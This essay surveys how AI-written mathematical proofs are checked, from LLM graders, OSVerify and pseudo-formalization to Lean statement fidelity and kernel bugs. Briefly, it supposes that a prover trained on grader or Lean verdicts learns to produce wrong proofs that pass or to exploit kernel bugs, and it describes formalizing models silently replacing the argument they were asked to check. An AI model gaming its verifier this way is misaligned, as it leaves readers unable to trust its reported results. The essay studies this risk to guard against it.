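An acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by $a/b$, which is 9 for this grader. If one proof in ten is correct, an acceptance raises the odds from 1 to 9 to even. Raising them to 9 to 1 would require $a/b$ to be 81, so the grader could accept only about 1.1% of wrong proofs.

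A grader's acceptance is therefore stronger evidence that a proof is correct when the prover is strong. In First Proof's October batch, GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems out of ten. If this grader accepted one of its proofs, the proof would have about a 95% chance of being correct. Humanize solved none of the ten, so the grader would have been wrong to accept any of its proofs. For the same reason, a grader's accuracy on a benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong proofs is a weak predictor of how useful it will be on open problems.

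### Sixty-four attempts

Many systems write a large number of proofs and keep one that the grader accepts. This raises the chance of finding a correct proof, but also the chance that a wrong one gets through. Suppose a grader accepts only 5% of wrong proofs, and a model makes 64 independent attempts at a problem it can't solve. The chance that the grader accepts at least one is

$$1-0.95^{64}\approx 0.96.$$

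A single attempt would have had a 5% chance of a false acceptance, and 14 attempts are enough to make one more likely than not. If the system reports only the accepted proof, a reader cannot know about the 63 others.

Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to repeat the same mistake on the same problem. In an extreme case, all 64 attempts at a problem contain the same error, and the grader misses it every time on 5% of problems and catches it every time on the rest. The grader still accepts 5% of wrong proofs overall, but it accepts at least one on only 5% of problems, instead of the 96% for independent attempts. Real systems fall somewhere in between, so 96% is closer to a worst case than a forecast. However, training a prover on the grader's verdicts can raise the 5% itself, because it rewards the kinds of wrong proof that the grader accepts.

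Using several graders to check a proof helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. If nine graders each independently accept a wrong proof 5% of the time, the chance that all nine accept it is about two in a trillion. But according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), nine frontier models used as judges provide only about as much independent information as two votes. With two independent graders, the chance that both accept the wrong proof is 0.25%.

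A model is particularly unreliable at checking its own proofs. *QED* (2026), which describes an open-source system for research problems, reports that its developers first used the same model to write and check proofs, in separate conversations. The checker shared the writer's habits of reasoning and often missed subtle flaws, a problem that more votes from the same model would not have fixed. The developers therefore switched to a more independent checker.

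### Checking a proof in pieces

A grader that misses errors because it judges a long proof all at once may do better with one piece at a time. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* borrows this idea from formal proofs but keeps the mathematics in ordinary language. A model rewrites the proof as a series of modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. It then checks each module separately, assuming the results that module relies on are correct. A final step collects the reported errors and filters out those that don't matter.

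The paper illustrates this with an attempt at a 2024 IMO problem. One proposition shows that a set $S$ cannot contain both $d$ and $-d$. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all nonzero members of $S$ have the same sign. The set $\{1, -2\}$ satisfies the first condition but not the second. To catch the error, someone reading the whole proof has to remember the proposition's exact statement from several steps earlier. The rewritten version puts that statement next to the argument that misuses it, and the checker found the mismatch.

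The researchers tested the method on 16 solutions from First Proof's second batch, in which the referees had identified 24 errors. They used GPT-5.5 and let it search the web to check definitions and citations. They also had it compare the theorem each solution proved with the one in the problem, which should catch solutions to the wrong problem. One run of the method found 66% of the errors identified by the referees, compared with 54% for a grader that read the whole proof. For each method, about three-quarters of the reported errors matched one the referees had identified. Repeating the checks raised the new method's share to 71% but barely changed the other grader's.

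The difference between 66% and 54% of 24 errors is only about three errors. Only three of the 16 solutions were correct, too few to measure how often the method would reject a correct proof. Some of the unmatched reports may describe real errors that the referees didn't list.

Rewriting a proof can introduce new problems, since the model might repair a gap without saying so or misstate a correct lemma. An optional step compares the two versions and corrects discrepancies, but the same model does the comparing. To reduce this risk, the researchers suggest training models to write their proofs in this format from the start.

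### Checking proposed errors

The other approach is to have the grader judge one possible error at a time instead of a whole proof. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built OSVerify around two tasks. In the first, a model searches for possible errors in the whole proof, then in each half, then in each quarter, always with the full text available. In the second, a model judges each proposed error as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. It judges each error 16 times, and OSVerify rejects the proof if enough of the 16 judgments for any one error are "serious".

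Judging a single proposed error is much easier for a language model than judging a whole proof. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b judged whole First Proof solutions, it ranked a random wrong solution as more suspicious than a random correct one 68% of the time. When it judged proposed errors instead, it ranked a serious error above a harmless or imaginary one 90% of the time.

The method is "one-sided" because it treats the two kinds of mistake differently. Correct proofs of hard problems are rare, so losing one is expensive. Nie and colleagues therefore fix the proportion of correct proofs that the grader may reject, for instance at 5%, and then try to reject as many wrong proofs as possible. The remaining proofs go to human experts. If $r$ is the proportion of wrong proofs rejected and $s$ the proportion of correct proofs rejected, the average number of proofs that experts must read for each correct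 one they receive is

$$1+\frac{(1-p)(1-r)}{p(1-s)}.$$

This is 1 divided by the proportion of acceptances that are correct. The table applies it to the results on First Proof solutions, with $s$ set to 5% for each grader.

| Grader | Wrong proofs rejected | Proofs to read per correct one, if 1 in 10 is correct | If 1 in 100 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10 | 100 |
| Vote on the whole proof | 35.9% | 7.1 | 68 |
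| OSVerify | 58.0% | 5.0 | 45 |
| OSVerify with further training | 62.3% | 4.6 | 40 |

OSVerify saves experts a good deal of reading, but even after training it accepts more than a third of wrong proofs. The researchers used fairly weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the grader to solve, and stronger models should do better. But they chose the rejection threshold on the same proofs they used to measure the results, so the figures somewhat overstate how well it works.

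Breaking up the proof and checking the reported errors work well together. On a set of olympiad and Putnam proofs, Nie and colleagues had OSVerify's second model check each error that the pseudo-formal method reported. With the threshold set to keep every correct proof, the combination rejected 92.6% of the wrong ones, while simple voting on the pseudo-formal method's verdicts rejected none. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a similar design that confirms each flaw before reporting it. In a small test on research-level proofs, this design caught all ten invalid proofs and passed eight of the eleven valid ones, while graders built on GPT-5.4 without it repeatedly passed invalid proofs.

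OSVerify has also found errors outside benchmarks. Besides the mistakes in OpenAI's eleven preprints, it found one in an early version of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than fifty years. Human readers and twelve rounds of review by other AI models had missed the error. The corrected proof establishes the conjecture.

### Flags in published papers

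A reader can often check an error that an AI reports quickly, but when the AI accepts a paper, the reader has nothing specific to check. AI is therefore useful for finding mistakes in papers even if nobody trusts its approval. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five were real. Some of its reports included counterexamples to theorems in the papers.

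One of the five was a 2023 paper that Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, wrote with a former student. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol reported that the proof of one theorem described certain kernels incorrectly, but that the theorem still seemed to hold with the correct description. The student had noticed the same mistake a few months earlier. Castillo-Ramirez says that if someone claims a lemma fails for $n=2$ and shows why, checking the claim takes a few minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

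Five real errors out of five is encouraging, but it is a small sample. If only 55% of such flags were real, all five would still be real about 5% of the time. Castillo-Ramirez also doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers, and the research on pseudo-formalization suggests there could be many. In a test on 100 papers whose authors had later corrected an error, the method missed roughly 40% of those errors even after eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini.

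## What a computer-checked proof settles and what it leaves open

Lean checks every step of a proof, while the people and models who grade natural-language proofs can skim or excuse gaps. But a proof that passes establishes only one exact formal statement, which may not be the theorem in the paper.

### From statement to kernel

Here is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even, as someone might write it in Lean:

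```lean
theorem even_sum (m n : ℕ)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement. It means that if $m$ and $n$ are natural numbers, with $m=2a$ for some $a$ and $n=2b$ for some $b$, then $m+n=2c$ for some $c$. This version writes out the definition of "even", but the meaning of a longer theorem would depend on definitions from elsewhere, usually from Mathlib, Lean's main library of formalized mathematics.

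The last three lines are instructions for building the proof. Two extract $a$ and $b$ from the assumptions. The third offers $a+b$ as the number $c$ and calls `omega`, a routine for simple arithmetic, to show that it works. From these instructions Lean builds a proof term, which records the complete argument. Here the term is essentially a pair containing the number $a+b$ and a proof that $m+n=2(a+b)$. The kernel, a small part of the program, works out from Lean's logical rules what the term proves. If that doesn't match the statement, the kernel rejects the proof.

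Most of Lean's code can therefore contain bugs without putting the result at risk. If `omega` made a mistake, it would produce a bad term and the kernel would reject it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, also points out in slides from March 2026 that users can export a proof and check it independently (de Moura, *Lean*).

The kernel accepts axioms without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three, including a form of the axiom of choice, but an author can add more. An author can also write `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean then issues a warning but still processes the rest of the file. One command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any placeholder, so a reader can quickly check whether the author assumed anything extra.

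### Where the compactness argument stops

The fluent proof that used "compactness" to get a single $N$ for every $x$ in $[1,2]$ would fail in Lean at that step. Mathlib contains the theorem that a continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum, but applying it requires a proof that the function is continuous. The writer has no such proof for $N(x)$, so that goal would remain unproved.

The writer could put `sorry` there, but it would show up in the list of axioms. Or the writer could add the missing claim to the theorem's assumptions. Lean would accept the result, but the theorem would now begin "if a single $N$ works for every $x$", which assumes nearly all of the hard part of the proof.

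Assuming a lemma openly can still be reasonable. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a study of 100 conjectures, includes Lean proofs that take a compactness lemma or some other geometric fact as a labelled assumption because Mathlib doesn't yet include it. The study's counterexamples needed almost no such assumptions, because each was an explicit object whose properties could be proved one by one.

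Lean would have stopped many of the errors in First Proof's June solutions in the same way. ChatGPT would have had to prove the theorem it attributed to Guth before using it, and Lean would have rejected a result about almost every starting state where the argument needed one about all of them. Lean would not necessarily have caught the made-up definition in Momus's solution to problem 10, because it accepts any well-formed definition and would pass a valid proof about the wrong property.

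### Seventeen million lines

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude. The hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on one vertical line in the complex plane. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published no readable proof, only about 17 million lines of Lean code, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the nonprofit that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and declared "full confidence" the next day.

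According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge admits that the code is "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". Useless steps would be a reason for suspicion in a natural-language proof, but in a formal proof they don't make the necessary steps any less valid. The author's reputation doesn't matter either. In *From Trust to Verification* (2026), de Moura told the Simons Foundation that what mathematicians love most about Lean is being able to work with people they have never met.

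The Lean and Mathlib organisations also checked that Alpöge's code stated the right hypothesis. People have to do this check, but it is a small job compared with reading the proof. Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines, as the claim that if the zeta function is 0 at $s$, and $s$ is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of $s$ is 1/2. The exception for 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function on the complex numbers needs a value at every point, so Mathlib assigns one.

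Mathematicians still lack a readable account of the argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the problem, requires publication, general acceptance and at least two years of scrutiny before it pays.

### The right proof of the wrong statement

Statement fidelity means that the formal statement says the same thing as the mathematical claim people care about. One wrong symbol can destroy it. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Here is a plausible attempt to state it in Lean:

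```lean
∀ n : ℕ, n > 2 → Even n →
  ∃ p q : ℕ, (p.Prime ∧ q.Prime) → n = p + q
```

The second line means that there are numbers $p$ and $q$ such that, *if* both are prime, they add up to $n$. The condition is false for $p=q=4$, since 4 isn't prime, and an "if" statement with a false condition is true in logic. The formal statement therefore holds for every $n$, whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true. The correct version has "and" (∧) in place of the last arrow.

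A theorem can also be vacuous, meaning that it is true because nothing satisfies its assumptions. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) treats this as the most important failure that successful compilation can't rule out. The conjecture is that certain curved spaces must be highly symmetric. The Lean proof originally took results from published papers as assumptions, so if those assumptions had contradicted one another, it could have proved anything.

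To test this, the researchers had a GPT-6 Astra agent try for several hours to prove a case they believed was out of reach, or to refute one of the published results. The agent did not prove the case, but it found that two of the assumptions were wrong. One accurately copied a false claim from the literature, and the other did not match its source. The researchers then removed the assumptions one at a time by proving them in Lean. A proved lemma may still differ from the published one it came from, but the main theorem no longer depends on the two matching.

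Even a faithful formal statement may cover only part of what a paper claims. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes the proposition in Lean, the theorem in the manuscript and the achievement in the announcement, all of which can differ. For example, OpenAI's papers of 4 December 2026 disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which said that a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must also have the sphere's smooth structure, the extra information needed to do calculus on a space. Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. But the papers also claim that there are infinitely many such spaces, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out.

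Sometimes a paper's conclusion depends on a published theorem as well as the result a computer checked. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model found a group and two sums of its elements, $a$ and $b$, that multiply to give $ab=1$ but $ba\neq 1$. Irving Kaplansky had conjectured that this was impossible. Lean checked the result, but the checked statement leaves out the paper's further conclusion that the group is "non-sofic", meaning that finite permutations can't approximate it. To accept that conclusion, a reader also has to trust a theorem by Elek and Szabó.

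Authors can help readers compare a paper with its formalization by publishing their own comparison. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) has a table that matches its theorems with the Lean code that proves them, and an appendix that explains the differences. For example, one formal definition requires every point of a graph to have at least seven connections, while the paper requires five. The stricter condition comes from an OpenAI lemma that the formalization reuses. The difference doesn't matter because every random graph in the paper has more than seven connections at each point.

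Language models can help with this too. In the study of 100 conjectures, one model translated each Lean statement literally into English, with instructions not to repair anything. A second model compared the translation with the original conjecture, looking for changed conclusions, missing assumptions and signs that the statement might be vacuous. The second model could make mistakes like any other model grader, but it compared short statements instead of long proofs, and a person could check its objections quickly.

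### The Connes dispute

Both sides of one dispute in 2026 had Lean code. Mathematicians can build an algebra of infinite matrices from any group, and different groups often give the same algebra. Alain Connes conjectured that this never happens for certain rigid groups, known as ICC groups with property (T). In August, OpenAI announced a disproof in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Its model had constructed infinitely many different groups of this kind with the same algebra and formalized the argument in Lean.

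On Mastodon in September, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the abstract of a paper that called the disproof invalid. The abstract reports two independent failures, found by tracing the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean, and says the author formalized both obstructions without placeholders. It concludes that the conjecture remains open.

Lean can't prove both a statement and its negation unless its kernel or axioms are faulty. So if Lean accepted both sets of files, they must prove different statements. At least one side then misdescribed what it had proved, and counting placeholders can't show which side did.

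Two papers refute Connes's rigidity conjecture with counterexamples separate from OpenAI's. Zhou's *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (2026) constructs an explicit pair of groups. So does *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, a paper on Anthropic's website, whose two groups combine the same pair of smaller groups in different ways. The conjecture is therefore false even if OpenAI's construction has a flaw, and MathWorld's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* lists it as disproved. Sienicki and Sienicki note that Zhou's pair doesn't confirm OpenAI's stronger claim about an infinite family. They found no reports of a substantive error in OpenAI's argument, but only one assessment in their collection covered it.

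### A false disproof that Lean accepted

The kernel is software too, so it can have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture that contained no placeholders. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number, halve it when it is even, triple it and add 1 when it is odd, and keep going, you always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was invalid because it exploited a bug in the kernel. According to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, the independent checker Nanoda had also accepted it.

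skybrian's excerpts from *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* describe how quickly the developers dealt with it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can never hold, and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix one hour later, and Lean's release notes (2026) date the corrected version to the same day. The bug was as serious as a bug in a proof checker can be. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts `False` can accept any theorem.

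Nanoda did not have Lean's bug, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar's file got past both kernels. Using several kernels protects well against accidental errors, because the same bad step would have to get past all of them, but it protects less well against someone who looks for a bug in each.

Lean's notes for the previous release, six days earlier, describe another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's developers made further fixes in a later version. According to Machine Logic's post, people have also found such bugs in Isabelle, another proof assistant.

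Lean's notes describe both July bugs as ways for malicious code to trick the kernel, so an author trying to prove a theorem is unlikely to trigger them by accident. The risk is greater for a model rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof, because training would reinforce a successful exploit just as it reinforces wrong proofs that a lenient grader passes.

A formal proof is easy to recheck after a fix. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, the files for OpenAI's ten August results specify Lean 4.32.0, which is older than both July fixes. Nothing suggests that the files exploit either bug, and anyone with enough computing power can rerun them on a newer version. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came months after the fixes, and independent checkers also examined it.

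### The paper beside the code

Many AI results now come as a natural-language paper together with a formal proof. It is tempting to conclude that Lean has checked the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why this doesn't follow. They asked GPT-6 Astra to turn a wrong proof into Lean. The theorem says that $p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\ge -1$, and the proof began with the factorization

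$$p(x)=(x-1)(x+1)^2.$$

This factorization is false, since at $x=0$ the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. The correct factorization is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, which makes the theorem obvious. GPT-6 Astra found it and returned a valid Lean proof. The successful check shows that the theorem is true, but it doesn't validate the original argument.

The same would probably happen to the compactness proof. A capable model formalizing it would find the continuity goal impossible to prove and would prove the theorem with the Baire category theorem instead. The reader would then have a wrong proof and a valid formal proof of the same theorem. As Bastounis and colleagues observe, a procedure that stops when Lean accepts a proof rewards the model for abandoning a faulty argument.

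They found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that smooth solutions can break down in finite time, along with a Lean formalization of "the results presented in" the paper.

| Theorem or estimate | Argument in the text | Argument in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| The cubic above is never negative | Wrong factorization | Correct factorization |
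| For a symmetric matrix $A$, the diagonal entries of $A^2$ add up to at least 0 | Change coordinates so that $A$ is diagonal | Add the squares of all the entries of $A$ |
| Lemma 8.6 of the Navier–Stokes paper | Bound uses four extra derivatives | Bound uses five extra derivatives |
| A bound on pressure in the same paper | One formula and method | Another formula and method, hard to compare |

Lemma 8.6 concerns an operation $N$ that differentiates a function on a two-dimensional surface along a fixed direction. It bounds the first $m$ derivatives of $N^{-1}F$, the function obtained by undoing $N$. We can check the bound by writing $F$ as a sum of waves. If $m+4$ derivatives of $F$ are bounded, the wave with frequency $k$ has size at most about $|k|^{-(m+4)}$. Undoing $N$ can multiply this by $|k|$, and taking $m$ derivatives multiplies it by $|k|^m$, which leaves $|k|^{-3}$. In two dimensions,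 about $r$ waves have frequency near $r$, so the total behaves like the sum of $r\times r^{-3}=r^{-2}$ over $r$, which is finite. Four extra derivatives are therefore enough, as stated in the paper. The Lean proof requires five because it uses a cruder estimate that needs $|k|^{-4}$.

This discrepancy seems harmless to the proof itself, because the function $F$ is smooth and so has as many derivatives as needed, and the Lean proof reaches its conclusion with the weaker bound. But a mathematician who used the four-derivative estimate in another paper would be wrong to believe that Lean had verified it. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is incorrect. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

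Their theoretical argument is less useful in practice. They argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do in general. This rules out a translator that is right about every text, but a specialist may still be able to compare one paper with one Lean file. That can take a lot of work, as Bastounis and colleagues found with just two estimates.

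The text therefore still needs its own review even when a formal proof exists. Sienicki and Sienicki report that all ten of OpenAI's August results had principal Lean proofs without placeholders, but one reviewer still recommended major revision of the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture because its analysis was too compressed to check. Another reviewer reported an error in a chapter on quantum information, but had been working from text extracted from a PDF. The extraction had lost a bar over a symbol, which turned a probability of failure into a probability of success. The objection was correct for the garbled formula but did not apply to the actual proof, and the audit withdrew it.

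### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, only some of which had formal proofs. They came from an evaluation in which a model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and they cover 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalized results could contain issues. A company representative said about half of the results were published without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

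Less than a day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the construction that the other two depended on. The three presumably had no formal proofs of their main theorems. If Lean had accepted a proof of a faithful version of a theorem, the theorem would have been true despite the sign error, and OpenAI would only have needed to correct the text. A formal version would also have shown the dependence, because a proof that uses a lemma can't be complete while the lemma is unproved.

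OpenAI also revised 14 other papers after an internal audit, correcting proofs, hypotheses and statements. These revisions and the three withdrawals affect about 2% of the manuscripts, but that counts only what the company found in the first few days. The true rate among the unformalized papers could be higher because the model attempted so many problems. If it wrote a wrong proof for each of the roughly 3,600 problems outside the published families, and OpenAI's checks accepted only 1% of them, about 36 wrong results would have been published, close to a tenth of the 372 families. The model probably gave up on many of those problems, which would lower the number, but informal checks would still have to be extremely reliable. Results with faithful formal proofs don't carry this risk, however many attempts failed before them.

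### What the Yang–Mills committee was for

A computer had checked OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions, but experts still had to examine it. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and physicists use it constantly, but nobody had shown that it is mathematically well defined. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October and kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five outside experts reviewed it. Hindustan Times reported that the members wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it.

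The committee accepted the proof in November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, by Douglas, Gross and colleagues. The committee also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. Checking the proof in Lean couldn't have revealed this omission, because a formal proof doesn't need to record where an idea came from.

Comparing the formal statement with the intended one is also much harder for this problem than it was for the Riemann hypothesis. The official description of the prize problem requires a theory with properties at least as strong as those in certain published lists of axioms. Translating these into Lean takes many definitions, and an expert in quantum field theory has to judge whether they describe the right object. The other half of the prize problem, the "mass gap", is to prove that the theory's lightest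 particle has positive mass, and this was still open in late November. Someone who read only that Lean had accepted OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof could easily think the whole problem was solved.

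## The case for grading natural-language proofs

After Lean had accepted OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, experts still had to judge whether the formal statement described the right theory and whether OpenAI had credited the right people. A formal check leaves work for human readers, and the case for grading natural-language proofs starts from there. It has four premises:

1. People write, teach and use most mathematics in prose, and formal libraries cover only part of it.
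2. A test should measure what users receive, and skill at writing formal proofs need not match skill at writing prose.
3. A formal check doesn't test whether a proof explains its result, credits its sources or teaches a reader anything.
4. Graders can judge prose reliably enough.

Each premise faces a serious objection.

### Prose, libraries and the cost of Lean

Formalizing a proof used to take so long that few people tried. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* quotes a 2005 estimate by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes about forty hours. At that rate, an eight-page proof, the longest that First Proof allowed in its second batch, would take about two months of full-time work, and research is usually harder to formalize than a textbook. In a 2024 Scientific American interview, *AI Will Become Mathematicians’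 ‘Co-Pilot’*, Tao said that formalizing one particular project would take a month, so people had to choose what was worth the effort.

Much of the effort of formalizing a proof goes into the background material. A Lean proof can cite a theorem only if somebody has already formalized it, along with every definition it uses. Mathlib covers some fields much better than others, which is why some of the Lean proofs in the study of 100 conjectures had to assume a compactness lemma. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University who formalizes her own work, says in her 2025 talk *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?* that the difficulty varies tremendously between subfields, and that some may need new foundations. She also estimates that most mathematics departments have few if any people actively using proof assistants.

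The obvious objection is that AI is reducing the effort that formalization takes. In November 2025, the amateur mathematician Eric Vergo gave an example in *AI-written mathematical proofs* (2025), an online discussion that Kevin Buzzard started. Vergo had run Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code for about 100 hours over a week, and it produced more than 3,000 lines of Lean about a family of polynomials, all of which Lean accepted. A year later, Alpöge released 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis. Riehl's 2025 verdict that formalizing frontier proofs takes "monumental human effort" no longer holds for the companies with the strongest models.

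But even OpenAI published hundreds of its October manuscripts without formal proofs, and people outside the companies still struggle to produce them. In a contest in the summer of 2026 that ranked formal proofs above every other kind of evidence, only 25 of 137 submissions contained a complete one. Many proofs therefore still have no formal version, though this reason for grading prose gets weaker every year. Even if formalization became easy, prose proofs would still need some grading because people would read and teach from them.

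### One contest, two kinds of proof

Chatbots usually write proofs in prose. A test that uses only Lean shows how good those proofs will be only if skill at Lean and skill at prose proofs go together, and we can't assume that they do. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, points out that formal and informal benchmarks test different things. For example, experts translated the 2024 IMO problems into formal languages before Google's systems earned 28 of 42 points on them, so the score didn't measure the ability to read a problem in English.

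The contest mentioned above allows a more direct comparison. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) covers ten problems that a group at the Technion in Israel posted in July 2026. Each gave a formula involving a constant such as π or e. The group had unpublished proofs of eight formulas, and the other two were open conjectures. Anyone could check the formulas numerically, so there was little doubt they were true, and the difficulty was in proving them. Leading models had failed on all ten when given a single prompt.

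Participants sent in 228 submissions containing 4,802 pages of prose and more than a million lines of code. Most of those who named their tools had used AI, and some had little or no mathematical training. The organisers asked for formal proofs first, then work in computer algebra systems (programs such as Mathematica that manipulate formulas exactly), then prose. They rank kinds of evidence by how much trust each deserves, from numerical checks at the bottom to Lean at the top.

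Mathematicians who knew the problems graded the prose, and a Lean expert graded the Lean code. On the eight problems with known proofs, they judged 54 of the 137 prose proofs correct, along with 25 pieces of code, all of which included Lean. The percentages in the paper also imply how far the two kinds of success overlapped:

| | Complete formal proof | No complete formal proof | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
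| Correct prose | 14 | 40 | 54 |
| Incomplete or wrong prose | 11 | 72 | 83 |
| Total | 25 | 112 | 137 |

Grading only formal proofs would have missed 40 correct arguments, and grading only prose would have missed 11 theorems that Lean had verified. In the 11 submissions with those theorems, nearly half of all submissions with a complete formal proof, the accompanying prose had a gap or an error. This weakens the suggestion that a system could find a proof in Lean and then write it up for readers.

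The table describes submissions, so it doesn't measure any one model's ability at either task. Participants chose their own tools, and some may have put all their effort into one format. One person graded each part, so a few entries could be wrong. Even so, the overlap is too small for a formal score to replace a prose score.

Numerical checks were an even poorer guide to whether the prose was correct. When a submission's code only compared digits, its prose was correct 6% of the time, compared with 52% when the code manipulated the formulas symbolically. Comparing digits helps show that a formula is true, but it hardly tests the argument for it.

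### What proofs are for

At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Tao asked the audience to assume that AI will soon succeed at a reasonable fraction of mathematical tasks. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports his argument that mathematicians then have to think about their goals. If the goal were only to collect true theorems, formal proofs would be enough.

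Many philosophers hold the Standard View, that a prose proof is correct only if enough work could turn it into a formal one. On this view, someone who grades prose is estimating whether a formal proof exists, and it would be better to settle the matter by producing one. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, deny that a proof's value comes from being formalizable. Logicians designed formal systems to fit arguments that mathematicians already found convincing, so a good prose proof can usually be formalized, but this isn't what makes it good. They conclude that generating correct proofs is not, by itself, a contribution to mathematics.

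The philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could say whether any mathematical statement is true. He thought it would doom mathematics, because mathematicians invent their methods and concepts while looking for proofs. Tao describes a similar danger in his talk *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*. He worries that AI will solve a problem people care about, perhaps with a proof checked in Lean, and nobody will understand the solution well enough to lecture on it. The field would then make no progress, because nobody could use the proof.

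Some mathematicians are less troubled. Buzzard thinks it is fine that no single person understands certain papers with many authors. He told Live Science that people were very upset when a computer helped to prove the four-colour theorem, which is now in textbooks. Marc Lackenby of the University of Oxford said that if AI did every step up to verification, "then you've won", though he also wondered what the point would be. This seems right for somebody who only needs to know that a theorem is true.

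Formal proofs can also explain. Macbeth (2025) gives an example from the 1983 IMO, where the task is to show that if $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the sides of a triangle, then

$$a^2b(a-b)+b^2c(b-c)+c^2a(c-a)\ge 0.$$

Let $x=b+c-a$, $y=c+a-b$ and $z=a+b-c$. In this notation, her solution starts from the expression

$$yz(c-a)^2+zx(a-b)^2+xy(b-c)^2.$$

The sum of any two sides of a triangle is greater than the third, so $x$, $y$ and $z$ are positive and the expression can't be negative. Expanding it and dividing by 2 gives the left side of the inequality. A computer can check both steps with standard routines, and a reader can see why the result holds. Macbeth had seen few AI-written Lean proofs in this style.

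In Science Friday's *Move over, vibe-coding. Vibe-proving is here for math* (2026), Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, says he expects an AI system that can prove an impressive theorem to be able to explain it too. He may be right, but the claim needs testing, and exposition was still the weak point of First Proof's best systems in October.

Somebody should read the prose to check that it explains the proof and gives proper credit. That doesn't mean the reader should also decide whether the theorem is true, since Lean could check the mathematics while people graded the exposition and citations. To justify grading prose for correctness as well, we need to know how accurate the graders are.

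### Whether graders are good enough

Critics object that graders miss errors that are fluently written, and that there are too few experts to do the grading. An expert reading two pages an hour would need about 2,400 hours to read the prose in the Ramanujan Challenge, more than a year of full-time work. Much of the work they would have to grade isn't worth reading. Litt counted about twelve papers on the main mathematics preprint server in September 2025 that mentioned the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem. As far as Litt could tell, AI tools had generated eleven of them, and all eleven were nonsense.

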